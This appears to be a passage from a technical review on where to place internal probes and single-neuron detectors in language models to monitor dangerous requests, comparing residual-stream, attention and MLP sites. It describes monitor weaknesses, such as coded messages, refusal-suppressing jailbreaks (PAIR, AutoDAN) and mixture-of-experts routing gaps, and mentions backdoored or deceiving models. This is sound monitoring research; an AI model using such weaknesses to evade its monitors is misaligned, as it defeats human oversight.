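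The classifiers in Spanioli and David are small logical rules on features from sparse autoencoders. When the rules could use only the last token at layer 20, they were 7.6 percentage points less accurate than a much larger probe with the same access. Letting them use every layer and every token closed most of the gap, but the overall result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added layers.

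Neither company reports a test of the attention output, the MLP output or the MLP hidden layer.

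## Residual stream, attention output and MLP output compared on dangerous requests

In April 2026, He and colleagues, four of whom work at Anthropic, published the comparison that both companies' reports lack. They trained a probe much like Anthropic's separately on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs of three open models. The residual stream probe never performed best, and on chemical weapons it was far behind the best probe. This is hard to explain, because a probe that reads the residual stream at every layer already has access to most of what the attention and MLP blocks add to it.

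### The same probe at three sites

The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In each, the probe concatenates the vectors from all layers and computes one score per token. It smooths these scores over a 16-token window, as Anthropic's probe does, and then averages the eight highest, so one alarming word has less influence on the result.

For biology, the researchers tested on two sets. One combined about 7,000 attacks on Anthropic's safeguards with 11,000 harmless chats, and the other was an in-house collection of biological conversations. For chemistry, they trained on synthetic requests and tested on 895 human-written attacks and seven sets of harmless text, such as exam questions and ordinary chats about chemistry.

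The table shows how far each site was ahead of the residual stream, in points of log-space AUROC (a point is 0.01):

| Model | Biology, attention output | Biology, MLP output | Chemistry, MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5 | −2.0 | +12 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | +3.6 | +6.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +2.4 | less than +2.4 | +10.9 |

The −2.0 is the MLP output's margin over the stream in Llama, calculated from the paper's figures, which put the attention output 1.5 points ahead of the stream and 3.5 points ahead of the MLP output. The paper's summary that attention or MLP activations "consistently" beat the stream is therefore true only of whichever of the two did better. In chemistry, the attention output was up to 9.8 points behind the MLP output, and in the model with that 9.8-point gap, the attention output was at most 2.2 points ahead of the stream.

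The biology margins are small enough to be partly chance. Across repeated training runs in chemistry, scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 points in Llama, 0.9 in Gemma and 0.3 in Qwen. If biology scores vary about as much, Llama's biology results don't establish a ranking of the sites. The chemistry margins are too large to be explained by chance, and the researchers again found gains of 7 to 12 points over the residual stream in chemistry when they combined tokens in other ways.

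The chemistry scores are equally weighted averages over the seven harmless sets, though the smallest has only 50 examples. In that set, the highest-scoring harmless example determines the detection rate at every false-positive rate below 2%, a range that covers 65% of the logarithmic scale. This makes the set's score very noisy, but that set alone could not produce Llama's lead. A 12-point difference in the average would need an 84-point difference on that set, where the probe on MLP outputs scored only 62 points.

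A more serious doubt is whether the probes detect harmful intent. All the harmful chemistry examples are attempts to get past safeguards, while many of the harmless ones are exam questions. A site could therefore score highest because it makes the style of an attack easier to recognize, rather than the intent. In Llama, the same probe scored 99.9 points when the harmless examples were questions from MMLU, a standard exam benchmark, and 68 when they were real users' questions about chemistry. The second score better indicates how a monitor would perform in use.

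He and colleagues also taught the model a code, then applied the biology probe to coded messages without retraining the probe. The probe's AUROC was 0.9885, compared with 0.999 on plain text.

### What the three probes read

The "MLP activations" in this comparison are the narrow MLP outputs, not the wide hidden layers, as the first section explained. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B has a reported 262,000 parameters, which also rules out a probe on only some of the hidden layers. Eighteen hidden layers would need 258,048 weights and nineteen would need 272,384, and neither total rounds to 262,000.

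The figure fits the narrow outputs if the probe computes two scores, one per class, although the paper's formula has only one. The figure might instead be a count of operations, because the compute formula in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the same number for Llama.

The 12-point lead therefore applies only to the MLP output. He et al. didn't test the MLP's hidden layer, which is the site that matters for anyone hoping to use single neurons as detectors. A probe there would have more weights to fit from the same examples, and its lead over the residual stream might be larger, smaller or nonexistent.

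### The stream at every layer contains the sum of the other two

The difference between the residual stream after a layer and before it is $a_l + m_l$, the attention output plus the MLP output. Suppose a probe reads this combined update at every layer with weights $v_l$. Its score, leaving out the constant, is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{L-1} v_l\cdot(a_l+m_l) = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} v_l\cdot(x_{l+1}-x_l) = \sum_{l=0}^{L} (v_{l-1}-v_l)\cdot x_l,$$

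with $v_{-1}$ and $v_L$ set to zero. The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the streams. With two layers, one dimension and weights of 3 and 5, for example, the score is

$$3(x_1-x_0)+5(x_2-x_1) = -3x_0-2x_1+5x_2.$$

Any score that a linear probe can compute from the combined updates, another linear probe can compute from the streams. The reverse is also true if the first probe has the token's starting vector as well, because each stream is that vector plus all the updates so far. Smoothing and picking the highest windows happen after this step, so they don't affect the argument. (Gemma 2 rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream. There the equation holds only for outputs recorded after the rescaling.)

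A linear probe on the residual streams saved between layers can't read the MLP output $m_l$ alone, because it is always added to the attention output $a_l$. Input size can't explain the result, since each of the three probes on Llama takes 131,072 numbers. The probe on MLP outputs must have done better because it could read them separately from the attention outputs, or because of how the activations were scaled and how training went.

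### Why the stream could still lose

Probing the MLP and attention outputs separately could work much better than probing their sum. For example, if harmful requests shift the MLP output by 2 in one direction, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe on that output has an AUROC of 0.998. If the attention output has no shift in that direction and noise of 1.5, the combined update has noise of $\sqrt{0.5^2+1.5^2}$, or about 1.6, and the AUROC falls to 0.81. A probe on the residual stream would do equally badly unless it could use another layer to cancel the attention noise.

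But the stream could also do worse even if separation has no benefit, because streams at neighboring layers are nearly copies of each other. Suppose one recording is $s$, with a standard deviation of 10, and the next is $s+m$, where the new part $m$ has a standard deviation of 1 and contains the useful signal. Plain gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary most, so here it would learn about 400 times faster along what the recordings share than along the direction that isolates their difference. He and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. This helps when inputs have different sizes but doesn't fix the problem of inputs that nearly duplicate one another. They also stopped training early, based on validation results, so a slowly learned signal might never have had its full effect.

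Copies also change which layers a probe relies on. Suppose the first and last blocks each write a signal of the same size, along directions that no other block uses. The first signal appears in the residual stream after all 32 layers, so the probe can read it by putting a weight of 1/32 on each copy. The last signal appears only after the final layer and needs a weight of 1. The sum of squared weights is therefore 1/32 for the first signal and 1 for the last, and a penalty on this sum pushes the probe strongly toward the first. If the probe takes block outputs as inputs instead, each signal appears once and the penalty is the same for both.

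This might explain why the residual stream lost most in chemistry. Early layers can detect dangerous subject matter, but the harmless chemistry examples share that subject matter, and separating them from the dangerous ones probably depends on later layers. This is speculation, but the weights of the trained probes would show which layers they relied on.

The training settings may have suited some sites better than others. The paper gives one learning rate, $5\times10^{-5}$, for all the probes, and its method doesn't rescale the activations. Activations can differ greatly in size across sites and depths, and at a fixed learning rate, each update changes a probe's score more when the activations are larger.

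### The control that would decide it

He and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by training the same probe on the combined updates, $a_l + m_l$, from every layer. These updates have the same width as the streams and, apart from the starting vector, let the probe compute the same linear functions, but they don't contain the copies. If this probe did as well as the one on MLP outputs, separation would not be the reason, and a builder could get the benefit by subtracting each saved stream from the next. If it did no better than the probe on the streams, the benefit would probably come from separation, and the builder would need software that can record a block's output.

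Each probe in this test should have standardized inputs (each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and its own learning rate, chosen on validation data. Standardizing removes differences in size but not the duplication, so the combined updates are still necessary. As a further check, researchers could record the residual stream between the attention and MLP blocks as well as between layers. A probe on these recordings could recover both outputs by subtraction, so any remaining disadvantage would have to come from scaling or training.

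### Distances between class averages can mislead

One way to compare sites without training probes is to measure how far apart the average harmful and harmless activations are. A common measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, but it can give very misleading results when one site has a large component that all texts share.

If the harmful average is (10, 1) and the harmless average is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 99/101, so their cosine distance is about 0.02. Subtracting the shared 10 leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine distance is 2, the maximum possible. A linear probe separates the two classes equally well before and after the subtraction, because the constant in its score absorbs the 10. The residual stream carries forward whatever earlier layers wrote, including anything common to all texts, so cosine distance could make it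 look far worse than an attention or MLP output with the same signal.

Cosine distance also ignores noise. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the classes in this example hardly overlap. If it has a standard deviation of 5, the AUROC is 0.61. In both cases the distance is 0.02 with the shared component and 2 without it. A measure that takes noise into account is

$$D^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_1-\mu_0),$$

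where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the class averages and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within a class. This stays the same if someone shifts, rotates or rescales the activations. Estimating $\Sigma$ in 4,096 dimensions takes many examples, however, so it is usually easier to train a probe and test it on new data.

Ordinary distance has a similar problem, because multiplying all activations by ten multiplies the distance by ten without making the classes easier to separate. *HalluTracer* mentions a quick way of choosing attention heads by the distance between their class averages, and cautions that this depends on scale.

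Even at a single site, the direction from one class average to the other depends on how researchers extract the activations. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the direction calculated from the last token was almost perpendicular to the one calculated from the maximum over tokens at the same layer. Removing the first direction left the second essentially intact. A difference in direction between two sites would therefore mean little unless researchers extracted the activations the same way at both.

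### Attention and MLP outputs in 36 models

The MLP output's success in chemistry doesn't fit well with a larger study of individual layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the assistant version of each. Its probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts using the last token before the answer. In all 36 models, the AUROC averaged over layers was higher for the attention output than for the MLP output. The gap narrowed with depth.

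An average over layers can understate how useful the MLP output would be in a monitor, though. If the MLP output is poor in the first ten layers and as good as the alternatives afterward, it loses this comparison but may work just as well in a monitor that reads every layer. The study also used one token and ordinary AUROC, while He and colleagues used many tokens and gave most weight to low false-positive rates, so both results can be right.

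Weng and colleagues also trained probes on the stream before and after each block. If $x_l$ is the stream entering layer $l$ and $x'_l$ is the stream between its two blocks, the gains from attention and from the MLP are

$$\delta^A_l = \mathrm{AUROC}(x'_l)-\mathrm{AUROC}(x_l), \qquad \delta^M_l = \mathrm{AUROC}(x_{l+1})-\mathrm{AUROC}(x'_l).$$

The attention blocks made harmful prompts easier to separate, mostly in early layers. The MLP blocks' gains were close to zero or slightly negative, even though probes on their outputs did better than chance. Weng and colleagues suggest that the MLP output mostly repeats information about harm that was already in the stream. The block apparently did not make that information easier for a linear probe to read either. This is some reason to expect little from the MLP's hidden layer for recognizing openly harmful prompts, though a probe that is already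 nearly perfect has little room to improve.

### MLP outputs may reveal a coming refusal

A probe on MLP outputs might be detecting that the model is about to refuse. Weng and colleagues measured this tendency by converting the stream $h$ at a given point directly into scores $z$ for possible next tokens. They then compared a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

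$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

A block's contribution is the change in this number when the block's output is added to the residual stream. The researchers subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. In all 18 assistant models, the MLP blocks contributed more to this difference than the attention blocks did. Training as an assistant increased the MLP blocks' net contribution in every pair. It also moved the contribution toward the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contributions before this training and 64% after it.

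He and colleagues compared only models trained as assistants, so part of the MLP output's lead in chemistry could come from the models' tendency to refuse chemical weapons requests. A monitor that relied on this tendency would be weakest against attacks that suppress refusal. Weng and colleagues found such attacks, including some generated by the programs PAIR and AutoDAN, that weakened the refusal signal but left part of the harmfulness signal in the attention outputs.

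Nobody has tested this explanation for the chemistry result. One reason to doubt it is that, in reasoning models, the refusal signal was weak throughout the reasoning and strong only just before the answer, whereas He and colleagues' probe averages high scores from anywhere in the exchange. Repeating the comparison on base models would help settle the question.

Attention outputs carry information that some models use. In Gemma 4 12B, replacing the attention outputs from harmless prompts with those from harmful ones at selected layers raised refusals from 14 to 58 out of 100. Refusals fell to 16 when the original MLP outputs were also restored in later layers. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals stayed at 29 after the same replacement of attention outputs.

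Combining attention and MLP outputs may work better than using either alone. Weng and colleagues used a harmfulness score from the attention outputs and a refusal score from the MLP outputs to decide when to add a safety or helpfulness reminder to a prompt. Averaged over eight models and three kinds of error, the error rate was 38.1% with the attention score alone, 35.0% with the MLP score alone and 30.3% with both. The MLP score came from the formula above, not a trained probe, so this isn't a direct comparison of probes at the two sites.

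### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Attention outputs also had a small advantage in an earlier test on data unlike the training set. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred, at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared probes on the attention output with probes on the residual stream. They had ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm and used ten ordinary instructions as harmless examples.

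They tested the probes on new data, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and 100 school mathematics problems. They counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it.

| Site | Accuracy on held-out data | Accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Residual stream | 0.89 | 0.60 |

The gap between the sites grew from one percentage point on familiar data to five on new data, but the drop at each site was much larger than the gap. The probes on the residual stream usually classified the mathematics problems correctly but missed many harmful requests. Because the threshold was fixed, some of these misses may reflect a shift in all the scores rather than a failure to rank harmful requests above harmless ones.

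These probes each read one layer, so overlapping inputs from different layers can't explain why the stream probes did worse here. Reading the attention output separately could help in this setting, because a single reading of the stream doesn't show what the latest attention block added. But Shah and colleagues used one learning rate for both sites, and there are signs of poor training. The average AUROC on held-out data was 0.97 for the attention output and 0.88 for the stream. The worst stream probe scored 0.37, which is worse than guessing on a familiar kind of data, so it may not have trained properly.

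The dataset was also very small, with ten harmful and ten harmless prompts per probe, so a tenth of the data was two prompts, although each contains many tokens. The 55 probes were nearly identical. Shah and colleagues put the probes' weight vectors into a matrix and found that, in every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the matrix's total squared size. They interpret this as a simple geometry of harmfulness. The design could also explain it, because every probe used the same ten harmless prompts, and anything distinctive about those ten would appear in all 55 directions. At layer 16, the highest-scoring words for "weapon" included "terrorism", but also "the" and "Halifax".

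The study's repetition on Qwen2-7B covered only the attention output, so the comparison of sites depends on one model and a few hundred prompts. This is much weaker evidence than He and colleagues' chemistry result.

### Truthfulness in single attention heads

Researchers have studied attention as a place to put probes since at least 2023, when Li, Patel and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head in LLaMA-7B for *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and recorded each head's output at the last token of the answer. They recorded it before the matrix multiplication that expands it to the width of the residual stream, so each probe took only 128 numbers as input.

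Many attention heads did no better than chance. The best, in layer 14, classified 83.3% of validation answers correctly. Picking the best of 1,024 heads slightly overstates its accuracy, but luck can't explain the result. With about 1,200 validation examples, if every head were at chance, the best would score only about 55%. The random split could have inflated the accuracy more, since answers to the same question could appear in both training and validation data.

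Li and colleagues chose attention heads mainly because they wanted to change the model's behavior. They hoped to shift the activations of a few heads toward truthful answers and leave the rest of the model alone. The experiment didn't compare heads with the residual stream as places to detect falsehoods.

*HalluTracer* later made that comparison on other datasets of true and false statements. On the one dataset where attention heads and the residual stream clearly differed, the stream's AUROC was 0.018 to 0.023 higher in all five models. The method averages separate probes, so it doesn't have to learn one set of weights for many overlapping streams. It also standardizes the inputs for the attention heads.

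The choice of head also mattered less than Li and colleagues' results would suggest. In three models, using a random head from each layer lowered AUROC by at most 0.007, and using the worst one lowered it by at most 0.037. The heads' predictions were strongly correlated, so averaging over all layers probably compensated for a poor choice in any one layer. These datasets test truthfulness, not dangerous requests, but the results show that attention output doesn't always outperform the residual stream.

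## Single neurons in the wide MLP layer as detectors

None of the probes that He, Weng, Shah and their colleagues compared read the wide MLP hidden layer. A builder could train a probe on all the neurons in that layer, which takes labeled examples and brings the problems of a very wide input. Or they could pick a few neurons that already respond to deception or harmful intent and raise an alarm when those neurons fire, which takes no training. Most recent research is about picking neurons, and it has started a dispute about whether a single neuron means anything by itself.

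### Choosing neurons without labels

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons as detectors in open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate each one most strongly, an automated description of it, and a list of words that its output favors. The selection required no labeled examples of harmful text.

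In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the model they fine-tuned to write them. On automated metrics, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. A neuron deep in the network can catch paraphrases that a keyword list misses, because it responds to information the model has computed from context. A trained classifier can combine many signals and be fitted to the kind of text it will monitor. It could lose some of its advantage on unfamiliar text, because it may have adapted to quirks of its training examples, which a neuron chosen from its description cannot have done.

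Choosing neurons without labels also avoids selection bias. Suppose a builder has 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples, computes the AUROC of each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and keeps the best. Even if every neuron were independent noise, the best one would score about 0.77. With 500 examples of each kind, it would score about 0.59. A builder who selects neurons by their descriptions and only then measures them on labeled examples gets an unbiased estimate, even from a small test set.

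### Translating a neuron's output into words

Each neuron $i$ pushes the residual stream along a fixed line, given by its column $w_i$ of $W_{down}$, by an amount that depends on the context. To find out what a push along $w_i$ does, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The J-lens measures how a small change in the stream at one layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later. In a single prompt, calculus gives this effect as a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, from the stream $x_{l,t}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$ to the final layer's stream at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The method then averages over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

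$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right].$$

The model's matrix $W_U$ converts the final stream into a score for every word or word piece in its vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output vector $w_i$ by $J_l$ and then by $W_U$ gives $W_U J_l w_i$, a list of scores whose top entries are the words the neuron makes more likely on average.

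The averaging picks out tendencies that hold across contexts. A direction's effect on the score for "John" averages 1 if it raises the score by 1 in every prompt, but 0 if it raises the score by 2 in half the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the rest. The lens would therefore miss a neuron whose effect reverses with context, as some truth signals do when a statement contains "not".

The lens also works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, calls it limited but useful, for instance for generating hypotheses when auditing a model.

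A builder can also apply the J-lens directly to the residual stream. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, which is in effect a linear probe that needs no labeled data. In a model disposed to write malicious code, the readouts included "secretly" and "trick". So being able to detect deception without labels is not in itself a reason to prefer the MLP's hidden layer.

### One output, several causes

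In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the J-lens to study what neurons add to the residual stream, in response to the long-standing objection that one neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

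The 1% figure is encouraging for anyone who wants to understand or steer a model, but it is much less informative about false alarms, which depend on what makes the neuron fire. In the paper's example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds one concept, since the output is the same word both times. But a builder who saw it fire on password cracking and used it to detect hacking would also get false alarms on prompts about the Gospel's author.

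Neuron 2,760's automated description doesn't mention John, so searching the descriptions for that name would not find it. A monitor that checked only for high positive activations would also miss it. A gated neuron's activation can be large and negative if its gate is open and its other sum is below zero. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so what it adds to the stream points along $-w_i$.

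Choosing neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly relies on text that researchers ran through the model. A neuron chosen this way may respond to stories about fraud but not fire when the model itself is lying. Asad and colleagues found little sign that a direction for recognizing deception was active when the same models deceived. Good results on harmful text are therefore weak evidence that the method would catch lies.

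### Looking for what fine-tuning changed

Neurons may be more useful to an auditor inspecting a model before release. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They did this in models that researchers had deliberately given one of three flaws:

- a backdoor, meaning a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly much more widely
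- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, although those outputs seem to have nothing to do with it

The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviors and helped an auditor discover hidden ones. Some of the methods work from the weights alone, which is an advantage with backdoors because a monitor that reads activations can't detect the behavior until someone supplies the trigger.

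Fine-tuning doesn't renumber neurons, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 can be compared directly with the same neuron in the base model. Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. If this is generally true, descriptions of a base model's neurons should stay roughly valid after fine-tuning, though a monitor's alarm thresholds might need to change.

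"Unlearning" is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. In tests on public models that had gone through unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model may therefore still need a misuse monitor.

### Does a neuron have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the strongest general case for reading neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, had helped establish the opposite view years earlier. The essay counts each neuron as two "poles", one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

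Earlier estimates of neuron interpretability were far lower. In a 2023 Anthropic study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Also in 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started reported that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, and argues that researchers wrongly blamed superposition for problems caused by poor architectures.

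The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that begin detecting related text as training continues. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that is one job or two is partly a matter of taste, and Cammarata warns against treating the figure as precise.

How specific a neuron is also depends on how strongly it has to fire to count as a detection. One neuron's strongest activations are about Donald Trump, while its weaker ones include MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the *Titanic* when strongly active and to ships and steam engines when weakly active. A high threshold therefore keeps a monitor specific, while a low one lets in related subjects, which for a neuron that responds to nerve agents might include ordinary pesticides.

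A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic but covers only one model in detail, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all their effect.

An AI agent then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

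- A judge model given only the description predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activation token by token. When strong activations were replaced with simulated ones, this undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- An agent wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

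The 95% measures whether a description predicts the neuron's activity, not how accurately a monitor would work. A monitor has to infer from the neuron whether a text is dangerous, and a neuron could match its description perfectly but miss most dangerous requests because they concern something else. Random text is also an easy comparison, since a judge who can tell passages about toxins from passages about football may still be unable to tell a poisoner's writing from a toxicologist's.

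Other work finds single neurons with more than one meaning. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that groups the texts that activate a neuron and explains each group separately. In one example, one neuron responded both to statements about causes and to certain uses of prepositions. This is compatible with the 1% finding, since a neuron can have two meanings in different texts without adding both at once.

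*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, argues that results like these depend on the prompts researchers study. But one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate bad behavior in situations nobody has seen. The same objection applies to a neuron monitor, because its builder knows how the neuron responds to ordinary text but not how it responds to an attacker's text.

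### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues also claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. On each token, they kept the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. Removing 92.2% of the neurons this way raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how far this holds in other models. The study fixed the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every neuron runs on every token. In all four dense families, the share fell as models grew, in Gemma 3 from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons nevertheless rose:

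| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both sides can cite these numbers. A falling share means that each neuron is more selective in its strong activations, which is useful for finding detectors. But nobody can read 286,000 neurons per token, so fully explaining what a model is doing gets harder as it grows, even if each neuron is clear on its own. inneratom-ai had not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate, so the post's title goes further than its evidence.

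A monitor needs only the few neurons that bear on one danger, not a full account of the layer. A small rise in average loss after weak activations are removed doesn't show that such neurons exist, or that the removed activations are useless. Suppose some weak activations matter for one token in 1,000, and removing them makes the loss on those tokens five times as high. If those tokens start with typical loss, the average rises by only 0.4%. The removed activations could therefore include signals of deception.

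### Two hundred neurons for one grammatical choice

For a narrow behavior, the number can be much smaller. Arora and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, which are small sets of units that account for one behavior. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the choice, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

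To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}},$$

where the three terms come from running the circuit alone, nothing and the complete model. If the model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone prefers it by 3.8, and the preference is zero with everything replaced, the faithfulness is 0.95. They also replaced the circuit itself and left the rest alone, which should destroy the preference.

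Circuits of neurons from the hidden layer were about 100 times smaller than circuits of single coordinates from the MLP output. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A neuron at two different tokens counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower.

The hundredfold difference follows from the architecture. A neuron with activation 1 adds its output vector to the residual stream, which generally changes all 4,096 coordinates slightly. The difference could be decisive for a monitor limited to a handful of units, but not for an ordinary linear probe, which can combine those changes.

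Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that represented intermediate steps, such as the state a city is in when the question asks for that state's capital. Changing these neurons changed the answer. Deception would be harder to study this way, because the method compares two specific next words, and a deceptive report may have no single word that distinguishes it from an honest one.

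### An earlier comparison in GPT-2

Kearney's MIT master's thesis, *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (2023), compared activations from different parts of the network and found that those in the wide first layer of the MLP blocks best represent basic linguistic concepts. Kearney knew of no earlier experiment that had made this comparison.

The model was GPT2-medium. The 12 concepts included whether a word is an adverb, a plural noun or the direct object of a verb, and whether a token has appeared before. Kearney scored each kind of activation at each layer by its accuracy, with 50% as chance. (The thesis labels the narrow vector that a block adds to the stream "residual", and the sum after the addition "output", so its tables are easy to misread.)

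This is the most direct evidence for the hidden layer, but it does not settle where to put a monitor. The concepts are properties of a word or its place in a sentence, whereas deception depends on a whole conversation. GPT2-medium is also small by current standards and has ungated neurons.

The thesis is also mainly about directions, each of which turns an activation vector into one number. A set of neurons can contain the best single directions without supporting the best probe. GPT2-medium's hidden layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so there are more chances for one of them to fit a concept. Kearney describes the nonlinear function as coming after these activations. Values recorded before that function would be weighted sums of the normalized stream, so a linear probe would gain almost nothing by using them instead of the stream.

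By comparing the direction each neuron reads with the direction it writes, Kearney also identified neurons in GPT2 and the larger GPT-J that erase information from the stream and others that preserve it. An erasing neuron responds to a signal and writes its opposite. Kearney did not look for one that erases a signal of harmful intent, but if one exists, a probe on the stream would do worse after its layer than before it, while the neuron itself would be an excellent detector.

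### When a neuron's expert does not run

In a dense model, every neuron has a value at every token. Many recent models use a mixture of experts instead. Their MLP layer consists of many small networks, the experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. If $E(x)$ is the chosen set and $g_e(x)$ the weight that the router gives to expert $e$, the layer's output is

$$m = \sum_{e\in E(x)} g_e(x)\,W_{down}^{(e)}\,h^{(e)} .$$

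If a mixture-of-experts layer has 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and the router picks four experts per token, the model computes 4,000 neurons for each token and leaves the other 60,000 uncomputed. The residual stream has values at every token, and its width stays the same.

A single-neuron detector in this layer misses every token that isn't routed to its expert. Suppose each token in a dangerous passage has a 10% chance of going to that expert. If the routing choices were independent, the detector would miss all of a 20-token passage 12% of the time. Real choices are not independent, and the expert might never receive an unusual phrasing of the same request.

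A probe on all 64,000 neurons would need values for the neurons that did not run, and the simplest choice is zero. A zero would then mean either that a neuron ran but did not activate or that it never ran. The probe might also learn to rely on which experts are active, which could indicate a text's subject more than its intent. If tokens were spread evenly across the experts, each neuron would have a value for only a sixteenth of the training tokens, so the probe would need many more examples to learn that neuron's weight.

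The monitor could calculate a few missing neurons itself with little compute, because a gated neuron requires only two weighted sums of the normalized stream. But the model never uses a neuron on the tokens where it is missing, so training has not optimized the neuron to respond sensibly to them.

inneratom-ai's results suggest that this is a serious problem. In mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective when measured on the tokens that the router sends them, and only then. A neuron that responds to any animal looks like a dog detector if it sees nothing but text about pets. In two models, the researchers sorted the same tokens into groups by similarity, ignoring the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. Much of the apparent clarity therefore came from sorting the tokens first. They haven't repeated this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the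 choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

The sorting matters to the wider dispute because Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figure comes from the same model. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%. That figure excludes the shared expert, a part of the layer that runs on every token, and they left all of its neurons in place. Counting the shared expert raises the share to about 18%, which implies that it has roughly 500 neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

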